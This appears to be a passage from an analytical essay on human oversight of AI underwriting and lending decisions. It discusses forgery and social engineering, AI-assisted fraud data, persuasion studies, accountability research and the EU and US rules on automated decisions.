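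The broker may also know something useful. An electrician's invoice that shows new wiring is a good reason to reverse a refusal, even if the broker sends it only to earn a commission. Professionals sometimes refuse good borrowers, as the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's study did.

However, the phone call would have the same effect if the shop really did have a fuse box. Pressure for more business makes it harder to override a recommendation to approve and easier to override a recommendation to refuse, whether or not the recommendation is right. In Cole and colleagues' experiment, payment for volume increased approvals of both good and bad loans. To show that pressure improves decisions, a company would need evidence that it mainly leads underwriters to approve good applicants who would otherwise be refused.

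A lender that has been too cautious should expect more defaults when it starts to lend more, so a higher default rate doesn't show whether the additional loans are worth making. Agarwal and Ben-David's figures allow a rough estimate of how risky those loans are. If the bank made 100 loans with a default rate of d before the change, it makes 131 loans with a default rate of 1.24d afterward, and the number of defaults rises from 100d to about 162d. If the original 100 loans are as safe as before, the 31 additional loans account for about 62d defaults, which means they default about twice as often as the others.

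If d is 4%, the additional loans default about 8% of the time, and the lender that breaks even at 10% should make money on them. If d is 6%, they default about 12% of the time and lose money. The calculation probably overstates the risk of the additional loans, because part of the rise in defaults came from the bank lending larger amounts to people it would have approved anyway.

A company could test the opposing claims more directly by letting sales staff contest a randomly chosen half of its refusals. If the contested refusals that underwriters reverse perform as well as ordinary approvals, the pressure is correcting excessive caution. If they lose money on average, the underwriters are giving in. The company would also need to separate reversals that followed a new document from those that followed only a complaint, since good results in the first group could hide bad results in the second.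 An insurer's claims would take too long to arrive, so it would need experienced underwriters to judge the same files without knowing who the broker was or what the original underwriter decided.

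## Social engineering of the underwriter

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating a person into a decision that serves the deceiver. Suppose the electrician's invoice that persuades the underwriter to insure the shop is forged. She has time to read it, and nobody has threatened her bonus. She decides in good faith but gets it wrong because someone has deceived her.

In the earlier model, commercial pressure changes the threshold above which the underwriter overrides a recommendation. Deception usually changes q, her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong. Suppose nobody blames her for mistaken overrides, so her threshold is only 10%, and her estimate for a recommendation to bind is 30%. The forged invoice lowers her estimate to 3%, and she accepts the recommendation. Better incentives wouldn't have helped, because she was already willing to override a recommendation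 she doubted.

Honest persuasion also changes q, and it should. To distinguish it from social engineering, it helps to ask whether the argument would still convince the underwriter if she knew everything the broker knows. A forged invoice would fail this test, while a genuine one would pass whatever the broker's motive for sending it.

Some fraud targets only the software, such as the hostile submissions that Roy and Singh included in their tests. If straight-through processing accepts a false application, the insurer loses money, and training underwriters can't prevent the loss because no underwriter has seen the file. If the system refers the file to an underwriter with a recommendation based on the false information, the fraud may deceive the underwriter too.

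### A silent broker, a forged statement and a false executive

If the broker knows that the shop has a fuse box and leaves the application's question about wiring blank, hoping that nobody will follow up, he is deceiving the underwriter even though every word on the form is true. A broker who doesn't know about the fuse box has only left the file incomplete.

A broker who knows a relevant fact but keeps quiet because nobody asked is harder to judge. Brokers present their clients favourably, and underwriters expect them to. It still seems fair to call the broker's silence social engineering if he knows the fact would change the underwriter's decision and is counting on her not to find out. Whether he has broken a legal duty is a separate question.

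Mortgage lenders have a similar problem with applicants who don't mention other property they own. Cotality's *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026) explains that this omission can hide debts, past foreclosures or a false claim that the borrower will live in the house. An AI system that looks for contradictions within the file may find none.

A forged bank statement is a clear case of social engineering if the underwriter believes it. If she knows it is false and signs anyway, she takes part in the fraud, like the underwriter who changes "fuse box" to "wiring updated" to get a better recommendation.

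The third case is a caller who claims to be a senior executive and demands an urgent exception to the guidelines. If the caller really is the chief underwriting officer, this is commercial pressure. An impostor can say the same words and make the underwriter fear for her career just as much, although nobody at the company would punish her for refusing. She may even be sure that the building's wiring is bad, since the caller's lie is about what will happen to her if she refuses. Management can deal with a real executive's demand by protecting people who refuse, but against an impostor the underwriter needs a way to verify who is calling.

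### When the AI system reads the same forgery

An underwriter with an AI system may see a false figure from a forged bank statement twice, once in the statement and again in a summary line such as "income confirmed at $7,500 a month". The AI system has only copied the figure from the forgery, but the summary looks like independent confirmation. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, warns that a confident AI summary built on false input can lead a person to approve fraud. This can happen without automation bias, because a good forgery may leave nothing in the file that contradicts the recommendation.

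A summary can also hide signs of fraud. Matt Seguin, who works on mortgage fraud at the property data company Cotality, once recognised a forged bank statement by the phrase "Withdrawal maid in store". He said in *Mortgage fraud risk rises again as new category takes top spot* (Sexton, 2026) that AI has largely eliminated mistakes like this. An underwriter who read only the summary would miss any that remain.

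Software that checks documents for signs of forgery can help, but its results are easy to misread. Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and 2% of them are fraudulent. The software catches 70% of the fraudulent applications and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. Then fraudsters start producing forgeries designed to pass, and the software catches only 10% of the fraudulent applications.

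| | Check catches 70% | Check catches 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 140 | 20 |
| Fraudulent applications cleared | 60 | 180 |
| Honest applications flagged | 490 | 490 |
| Honest applications cleared | 9,310 | 9,310 |
| Chance of fraud after a "clear" result | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Chance of fraud after a flag | 22% | 4% |

If p is the share of applications that are fraudulent, d the share of those that the check catches, and a its false alarm rate, then

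chance of fraud after "clear" = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)].

The underwriter sees "clear" in both cases. With the better check, a clear result lowers the chance of fraud from 2% to 0.6%. With the worse one, the chance is still 1.9%, so she has learned almost nothing. The total number of flags also falls from 630 to 510, which a manager might take as a sign that fraud is declining.

Having the underwriter read the statement herself may not help much. Suppose she can spot half of all forgeries. If she is equally good at spotting those the software misses, she will find 30 of the 60 that it cleared in the first case. But if she notices only crude forgeries that the software also catches, she will find none of the 60, and her review will add no protection against forgery.

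### How common AI-assisted fraud is

FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, warned banks in November 2024 about deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI. Since 2023, it had seen more reports from financial institutions of suspected criminal use. Criminals had altered or generated driver's licences and passports, opened accounts under false identities, and used those accounts to launder money from loan fraud and other schemes. Institutions often discovered the fakes when they reviewed account-opening documents a second time, which suggests at least some had passed the first review.

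FinCEN also mentioned criminals who impersonate executives, and cited news coverage of a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. The case involved a payment rather than underwriting, but underwriters also have the authority to commit a company's money.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints to its internet crime centre in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Most of that money, $632 million, was lost to investment scams. Business email compromise, in which a criminal uses a hacked or imitated account to get an employee to send money, is closer to the case of the false executive. It cost victims $3.05 billion in 2025, but complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of this, about 1%.

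The real share could be much higher, because victims often can't tell whether a fraudster used AI, as the FBI says of investment scams. But total losses from business email compromise were $2.95 billion in 2023 and grew by only about 3% over the next two years, while AI tools improved a great deal. An insurer needs protection against impersonators whether or not they use AI.

Mortgage figures show no sudden surge either. Cotality estimated that 1 in 118 US mortgage applications showed signs of fraud in the third quarter of 2025 (Russo, 2026, *Proptech Rides to the Fight Against AI-Driven Rental and Mortgage Fraud*). Sexton reports that the estimate was 1 in 112 a year later. Seguin attributes much of the latest rise to a shift from refinancing, which high interest rates have discouraged, to home-purchase loans, which require more documents that someone could alter. The risk also varies widely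 by property type, with signs of fraud in 1 in 42 applications for investment properties and 1 in 27 for multi-family buildings.

These estimates come from Cotality's fraud-scoring software, which finds signs of fraud rather than proof. They could be too high because some flagged applicants are honest. The software could also miss the best forgeries, as in the example where flags became rarer as forgeries improved. A stable index is therefore weak evidence that AI has made little difference.

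Lying about income seems to be the most common kind of mortgage fraud, making up 46% of Fannie Mae's fraud findings through 2024, according to National Mortgage News' *Mortgage fraud risk rising as housing market struggles*. Point Predictive (2026), which sells fraud detection to car lenders, attributes 45% of their exposure to false income and employment claims. It reports that fraudsters now generate synthetic payslips. It also says that most of the risk comes from borrowers who apply under their own names, so checking their identity wouldn't help.

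In the largest recent case, Australia's Commonwealth Bank reportedly suspects that borrowers fraudulently obtained about A$1 billion in home loans, some with AI-generated documents (Walsh, 2026, *Why Commonwealth Bank's $1 billion suspected loan fraud should change how we bank*). According to Information Age, two whistleblowers had accused a mortgage broker and a lender in the bank's private banking division of forging income statements. The bank also blamed fraud attempted through brokers and referrals (Mortgage Professional, *Commonwealth Bank uncovers $1bn in suspected home loan fraud*).

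All three accounts draw on reporting by the Australian Financial Review, and none gives the share of the loans that involved AI. If the accusations are true, some of the deception came from people the bank's reviewers had reason to trust. Whistleblowers helped expose the alleged deception, which suggests that an insurer or lender should make it easy for staff to report a colleague.

### What the persuasion experiments show

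A deceiver may also use AI to write messages or hold a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. The preprint, by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, first appeared in June 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while professional fundraisers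 raised them by about 7 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters given extra coaching. Participants also had trouble recognising false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05).

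A busy underwriter might not have time to check every claim an AI makes. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 74 minutes, far more than the 20 minutes in the earlier caseload example. An underwriter could reasonably ignore any claim made without evidence, however many there are.

But the study doesn't show that AI can talk a trained underwriter into a bad decision. Its experts were persuaders, and they tried to persuade online volunteers who had no file to check, no guidelines to follow and no duty to answer for the result. Questions about government policy also don't have right answers in the way that a question about wiring does, and the donation cost at most £1.

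AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0). This is only slightly encouraging, because it doesn't show how well knowledgeable people resisted either AI or human persuaders. A better test would give underwriters the same files with and without AI-written messages from a broker, and count how many bad risks they accepted.

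The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the policy experiments 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to protect an insurer, because an underwriter can bind a policy while she is still persuaded.

### Checking facts at their source

The best protection against a forged document is to get the information from another source. An underwriter can get an account balance from the bank, a salary from the employer's payroll records, a list of properties from public ownership records and the state of the wiring from an inspector. She also needs to find each source independently. Calling the number on a suspicious payslip proves little, because a forger may have chosen it.

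Suppose the lender in the example checks income at source for all 9,490 applications that passed the weaker document check, and that this catches 80% of the remaining fraud and rejects no honest applicants. The number of fraudulent applications falls from 180 to 36, and the chance of fraud in an approved file falls to about 0.4%. Better-looking forgeries wouldn't help the fraudsters, because the lender no longer relies on how the documents look.

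Source checks can take a lot of time. At ten minutes each, 9,490 phone calls would take nearly 1,600 hours, so lenders have good reason to get the data electronically. Russo describes a shift in rental screening from documents to payroll and bank data, based on an account from Vero, a company that sells such screening. Point Predictive similarly argues that lenders should verify applications without relying on documents, which it offers to help them do. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but it is sound even without their figures.

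Checks at source have other limits. A fraudster may have set up a fake employer to confirm the salary, and a self-employed applicant may have no payroll record. A source also answers only the question the lender asks. Confirming an applicant's salary won't reveal a second house, so someone has to search the property records to find one.

Lenders can catch some fraud by comparing files. Seguin gives the example of a batch of payslips that share a format but supposedly come from 20 different employers. An underwriter who sees only one of them has no reason to doubt it. New Zealand Police's *FCPN Product* (2026) also warns of organised mortgage fraud that repeats across several lenders and involves the same third parties. Software is good at finding such patterns, so an AI system could be more useful for comparing thousands of files than for verifying a single one.

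### Calling back and waiting

When a supposed executive calls to demand an exception, the underwriter should hang up and call the executive back on a number from the company's own directory. A familiar voice or face isn't enough to confirm who is calling, as the Arup case showed. FinCEN recommends live audio or video checks for customers because they may expose a deepfake. It also warns that a criminal may claim technical problems or ask to switch to another means of communication. The underwriter should become more suspicious if a caller gives reasons why a callback is impossible.

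A case from Oregon shows the value of confirming instructions independently. In April 2025, a city government fell for a business email compromise and sent over $6 million to a fraudulent account. The city was lucky that an earlier victim had reported the account a month before, so the receiving bank had already frozen it. That bank asked the sending bank whether the instructions were genuine. They weren't, and the sending bank recalled the money, according to the FBI. Checking before committing the money is much safer than relying on recovery, since the FBI's recovery team froze 58% of the money that criminals tried to steal in the cases it handled in 2025.

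A compulsory delay gives the underwriter time to do this. Suppose that making urgent exceptions wait until the next day costs the insurer $500 per request in lost business, and approving a false request costs $90,000. If the delay exposes every impostor, it pays for itself when more than 1 in 180 urgent requests is false (500/90,000). If underwriters don't call anyone during the delay, the insurer loses the same business without exposing any impostors.

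The rule also has to apply to real executives, and the underwriter needs to know that she won't suffer for making one wait. Otherwise an impostor only has to claim to be someone senior enough to skip the delay.

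## Whether the person who signs can answer for the decision

An underwriter who insures the shop because she believed a forged invoice has still signed the policy. If the shop burns down, her employer can say that the AI system only made a recommendation and that she has to answer for the decision because she made it. Whether this is fair depends on what she could have known and done at the time.

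### The argument for final responsibility

The case for placing final responsibility on the underwriter goes like this:

- She may refuse to follow the recommendation.
- She can know enough to judge whether it is right.
- She has the time to use that knowledge and enough independence to act on it.
- Anyone who could have recognised and rejected a bad recommendation is answerable for accepting it.

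So the underwriter is answerable for the decision.

The last premise is a common view of responsibility. People usually blame someone for what they controlled and either understood or should have understood. Under this premise, the underwriter has to be capable of doing better than the AI system on the file in front of her, but she doesn't have to be more accurate overall.

Sometimes an underwriter has the time, information and support she needs to override the AI. Suppose she has 20 minutes for the shop's file, the inspection report mentions a fuse box, and her manager supports people who override. If she signs without opening the report, the mistake seems to be hers, even if months of good recommendations from the AI explain why she stopped opening reports.

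Nearly all the pilots in the engine-fire simulation shut down a healthy engine because of a false alert, although they knew which other signs to look for. When almost every competent person makes the same mistake in the same conditions, it is odd to say that each of them fell below the standard of a competent person. Whoever designed those conditions should have expected the mistake. An underwriter is therefore easier to blame for skipping a report if her colleagues all read it than if none of them do.

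### An opaque score, an overloaded desk and a forged document

Suppose the AI system gives a loan applicant a score of 41 out of 100 without any reasons. Even with plenty of time, an underwriter who disagrees can't tell whether the system misread a payslip or noticed a pattern that she missed. She can find out how well such scores have predicted repayment on similar files, and she can look for a fact that the score probably leaves out. It is fair to ask her about those two checks, but the people who built, tested and approved the model should answer for the score itself.

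An underwriter at an overloaded desk may fully understand the recommendation and still have no time to check it. In the earlier example, three underwriters received 3,000 files, could properly check 1,260, and missed about 112 wrong recommendations. About 87 of those were in the 1,740 files that nobody had time to read, and the other 25 or so were in files that an underwriter had checked.

A manager can truthfully say that an underwriter could have read any one of those 87 files, but not all of them, because reading one more file properly would have meant leaving another unread. Investigators who start from a single loss will usually miss this, because they look at one file and find that the evidence was there.

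The underwriter is still answerable for what her signature certifies. If it certifies that she reviewed every document, as the signatures at Flagstar did, she makes a false statement when she signs a file she hasn't read, however heavy her caseload. She could leave the file unsigned or tell her manager that she hasn't read it. If the company punishes her for doing either, it also takes away some of her freedom to refuse.

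If a document was forged, the underwriter's responsibility depends on which checks her job required. If the guidelines told her to confirm the rewiring with the electrician and she had ten minutes to make the call, she is partly at fault for not making it, though the forger is much more to blame. If she called a number she had found independently and an accomplice confirmed the work, it is hard to see what else she should have done. In that case, she can explain her decision in full and has nothing to apologise for.

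### Authority, causal contribution, blame and liability

"The underwriter is responsible" can mean at least four things. She may have had the authority to make the decision. She may have causally contributed to the outcome, meaning it would have been different if she had acted differently. She may deserve blame for falling short of what people could reasonably expect of her. Or she may be legally liable, meaning a court could punish her or make her pay.

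The person who signs a decision often cannot answer for it. For example, an underwriter with eight minutes per file might sign the AI's $5,200 quote for the courier firm whose main driver had a drunk-driving offence, and the driver might then injure someone.

| | Authority over this policy | Contributed to the mistake | Deserves blame | Has to pay the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriter | Yes | Yes | Little, if she couldn't have read the file | No |
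| Manager who set the caseload | Not directly | Yes | Yes, if he knew how long a check takes | No |
| Developer of the AI system | No | Yes | Yes, if proper testing would have revealed the omission | Not to the injured person under this policy |
| Insurer | Yes, through its staff | Yes | Yes, if it ignored warnings | Yes |

The insurer pays even if nobody did anything wrong, because the policy it sold requires it to. The underwriter is the only individual in the table with direct authority over the policy, and people can easily assume from this that she deserves the blame.

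An underwriter can also answer for a decision without being to blame for it. She can owe her employer and the applicant an honest explanation of what she read and why she signed, and that explanation may show that the fault lay elsewhere.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named what happens when a person is blamed for an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the system and the people who designed and ran it.

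One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and concluded that there was too much water. They turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

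Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. A presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that, without the human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that this account leaves out the designers of the control room, the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance.

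The underwriter in the courier case could end up in a similar position. After the accident, the insurer looks at the file and finds a recommendation, a signature and a driving record she could have opened. The file doesn't include the caseload that month or the 200 accurate summaries that led her to trust the next one.

Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, so they don't show how often blame falls on the wrong person. The cases from finance are partly counterexamples. Flagstar agreed to pay the government, and the senior leaders responsible for its manual underwriting had to leave. The patients who objected to 1.2-second reviews sued Cigna and didn't need to sue its doctors. Big losses and lawsuits tend to fall on the company because it has the money. An underwriter is probably more exposed to internal discipline, such as a lost bonus or a dismissal, which outsiders rarely hear about.

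### Green's criticism of human oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make such scapegoating worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise that a person must be free to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

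His first complaint is that people can't do what these policies require. Restrictions on fully automated decisions are easy to avoid by adding a person who approves everything. When people really are free to disagree with the algorithm, they often do so badly. American judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. Policies on meaningful oversight typically call for reviewers who can override the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. But explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

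Green's second complaint is that having a human there to catch mistakes makes an agency feel safe using an algorithm it wouldn't otherwise trust, and lets it blame the human when something goes wrong. He cites the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

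An insurer can also be tempted to tell investors that its AI system judges risks better than people do while telling a regulator that an underwriter makes every decision. Green advises that if an algorithm is too flawed to use without frequent overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it.

This is a strong argument against using human review to excuse a bad model, but a weaker argument that human review can't work. Green himself says that most but not all of the evidence is unfavourable, and he mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He also leaves open how far better design could improve oversight.

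He considers it nearly impossible for people to check the quality of a system that predicts better than they do. That seems right for an opaque score, but less so for a file with details a person can check, such as a fuse box. A loan officer can be less accurate than the system overall and still recognise that it has little information about gig-economy incomes.

Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning of the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court was reassured that the judge in the case before it would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that can never change a decision. But a score, like a colleague's advice, can change some decisions without dictating all of them. The contradiction is in how the court defended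 that sentence, and it doesn't apply to an underwriter who follows the AI on some files and overrides it on others.

### Why name a decider at all

Even if reviewers catch few errors, there may be other reasons to have a named person decide. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, connect human oversight with accountability. A person can compensate a victim and be deterred by the threat of punishment, but an AI system can't. An overseer can also show empathy, which Corrêa and colleagues think leads to fairer decisions when someone's circumstances are unusual.

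The need to compensate people is a poor reason to name an underwriter, because an insurer or a bank can pay, and a court can order it to, whether or not any employee signed.

Deterrence is a better reason to require a signature. A signature makes a careless approval easier to trace to the underwriter who signed it, which should make her more careful. But it also makes a mistaken override easier to trace, which can push her towards always agreeing with the AI system. And it can't deter her from missing something she had no time to read.

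The benefit to applicants is perhaps the most convincing one. If a bank refuses the applicant on parental leave from the earlier example, she needs to reach someone who will look at her employer's letter and can change the decision, not a help desk that can only read out the score. Green objects that a right to human review after the fact puts the burden on people already harmed by the decision, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use that right. Cigna's expectation that only 5% of patients would appeal supports his objection. So appeals won't correct most wrong refusals, but that is no reason to deny a review to people who ask for one.

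An appeal requires someone who has authority and takes a fresh look at the evidence. It doesn't require the original underwriter to take the blame, and the reviewer may well be someone else.

### Does accountability make people check?

Holding people accountable may make them better at catching errors, which would be a further argument for naming a decider. In Skitka's flight experiment, people who felt the automated aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring followed more of its wrong instructions. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, also warns that accountability may erode if a computer system weakens its user's sense of moral agency.

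Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with another simulated flight task. They told some participants that they would have to account for their performance, and varied which aspect they had to account for. According to the summary in *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), automation bias fell when people were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An insurer that mainly questions its underwriters about turnaround times shouldn't expect the same benefit.

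Results with professional pilots were less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed, and telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. But pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance checked more and made fewer errors. The feeling may not have caused the checking, because a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check more. A reminder may also do little for people who already feel responsible for a plane full of passengers.

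Kupfer and colleagues ran the experiment closest to underwriting. Participants used an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. The dashboard displayed suitability scores and let them open more detailed information. The researchers gave one group general information, warned another that the system could make errors, and reminded a third that they were responsible for the decision. People who checked more chose more suitable applicants. The warning about errors led people to check more, but the reminder about responsibility did not.

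Spichak (2024) reports in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* that the study had 93 participants, or about 31 for each instruction. A study of that size would miss a moderate effect (half a standard deviation) about half the time, so it can't rule out that reminders help a little. Spichak also writes that information about errors led people to choose suitable candidates more often. In their summary, Kupfer and colleagues claim only that participants given this information checked more and rated their own decisions more highly.

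The warning gave people something to look for, while the reminder only told them that the decision mattered. An underwriter who is told "you are responsible for this file" still doesn't know that the system tends to miss driving records in free text. But nobody in the experiment faced real consequences for a bad hire, and being told you are responsible is much weaker pressure than expecting an audit.

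### Answerable to whom, and for what

The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always affects how people decide, but that only carefully designed forms of it make them think more self-critically. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse. They concluded that people think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience that is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and hasn't revealed which answer it prefers.

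An underwriter who expects a random file audit by an experienced colleague from another branch comes close to this, but one who answers to a branch manager with a premium target does not, because she knows which answer he wants. *Do the Right Thing* reports that, in a simulated meeting, professionals from advertising agencies sometimes gave more weight to information that the people they answered to would find acceptable than to the most accurate information. Accountability to that manager could therefore increase the commercial pressure on her, and she might look harder for reasons to approve.

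Accountability can have other bad effects. Hall (2015) cites studies that link it to more age stereotyping and to flawed performance evaluations, so a lender can't assume that underwriters who must justify their decisions will discriminate less. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, people who were explicitly warned that one AI system could lead to discrimination didn't follow it any less than the fair one.

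The other choice is whether an underwriter answers for how her policies turned out (outcome accountability) or for how she reached her decisions (process accountability). The second includes whether she read the inspection report and why she rejected its conclusion.

Outcomes are a poor guide to how careful a property underwriter is, because they depend so much on luck. In the earlier example, a sound building has a 1% chance of fire each year and a badly wired one has a 3% chance. At those rates, an underwriter with 100 badly wired buildings will still, in about 22% of years, have no more fires than a colleague with 100 sound ones. If only ten of her 100 buildings are badly wired, she can expect 1.2 fires a year to his 1.0, and a year of claims is almost no help in telling which of them is careful. If she is judged by outcomes, she also has a reason to refuse any unusual building, because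 a fire in a building she refused won't count against her.

Process accountability avoids this problem but has limits of its own. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found in three experiments that it led to better judgments than outcome accountability in simple tasks, but not in complex tasks in which the meaning of one fact depends on the others. Process accountability seems to help people analyse facts one at a time, such as whether the wiring is recent. Deciding whether a restaurant tenant, a wooden upper floor and an ageing alarm are acceptable together is more complex, and an underwriter may document each fact properly and still misjudge the combination. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews experiments that favour process accountability and warns of blind spots in that research.

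Process accountability still looks like the better starting point for an underwriter who works with AI. An auditor can ask her within a week whether she noticed the fuse box, while the fire may never happen. But the auditor has to ask about the evidence. If he only confirms that she completed the checklist, she will learn to complete it without examining the evidence.

### When European data protection law treats a decision as human

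Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a mortgage would normally have such an effect. A lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for the contract, if the law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

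European regulators anticipated that a lender might try to avoid all this by having an employee sign. Green reports that, under official guidance on the GDPR, human oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and that the UK's data protection regulator says rubber-stamping doesn't make a decision human. Reviewers must have the authority and competence to change the result, and must consider all the relevant information.

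Some of this guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that the human isn't really deciding, but agreement alone is a weak test. If the AI system is right on 95% of files, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 95% of the time, only five percentage points less than a reviewer who accepts every output. If the system is right on 99%, the difference is one percentage point. A lender could also satisfy the test by encouraging pointless overrides. Checking what reviewers read and whether they catch known errors is more informative.

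The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused her, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision about her.

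The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that any other reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated.

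So an underwriter's signature doesn't necessarily make the decision human. That depends on how much the score determines before she sees the file. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the court didn't rule on a bank whose staff draw strongly on the bank's own model. It also didn't specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". To rely on human review, a bank would need to show that its underwriters weigh other evidence and that this evidence sometimes changes the result.

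### The AI Act and the rules for other insurance

The EU's AI Act addresses this through the design of the system and the working conditions of the reviewer. Its high-risk uses of AI include assessing individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The credit category excludes systems that only detect financial fraud. The high-risk rules therefore cover the couple's mortgage but not the property policy on the shop.

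Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They should also stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, the bank or insurer that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

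These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. The law moved the start date to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring and for life and health insurance.

The two articles closely match the premises of the argument for final responsibility, which are that the overseer may refuse, can understand enough to judge, and has the authority to act. The articles are weakest on time. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for having no provisions on how long human oversight should last or how organisations should arrange it. A lender might send a well-trained underwriter 1,000 files a month and still argue that it gave her full authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the files, but the Act sets no minimum.

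The Act also assumes that oversight can work if a company arranges it properly. While the Act was still a proposal, a researcher argued in The Parliament Magazine that it should require randomised trials to test whether people can correct each high-risk system, and should bar any system with biases they can't correct. In his own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even over several rounds and with an explanation of the algorithm.

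In August 2025, EIOPA published an opinion on AI governance and risk management for insurance outside the high-risk category. The opinion explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, but creates no new law. Insurers remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from a vendor, and human oversight should be proportionate to the risk. An insurer therefore has more freedom with the policy on the shop than a bank will have with the mortgage.

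### American rules

State governments handle most US insurance regulation. In December 2023 the state regulators' association, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which applies only in states that issue it. Under the bulletin, insurers should have a written programme for governing their AI systems, with senior management accountable for it, and decisions must comply with existing insurance law whether or not AI supported them.

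The bulletin doesn't require a human to sign each policy. It treats how much a human is involved in the final decision as one factor in how strict an insurer's controls should be, along with the potential harm to consumers. An insurer that relies on human involvement without measuring what errors its underwriters catch might apply lighter controls to the AI system because of a review that corrects very little.

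American lending law similarly regulates the lender's decision without requiring an underwriter to make it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. Stating that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. For most home loans, the lender must also determine, reasonably and in good faith, from verified information, that the borrower can repay.

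Requiring a lender to give reasons for a refusal has an advantage over requiring only a signature. An applicant who learns that the lender counted a debt she has already paid off can correct the mistake, even if no human ever looked at her file. But the reasons have to be accurate. If an underwriter declines an application because of a score and then picks plausible reasons from a list, the applicant may spend months fixing something that didn't affect the decision.

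### What the firm owes and what the underwriter owes

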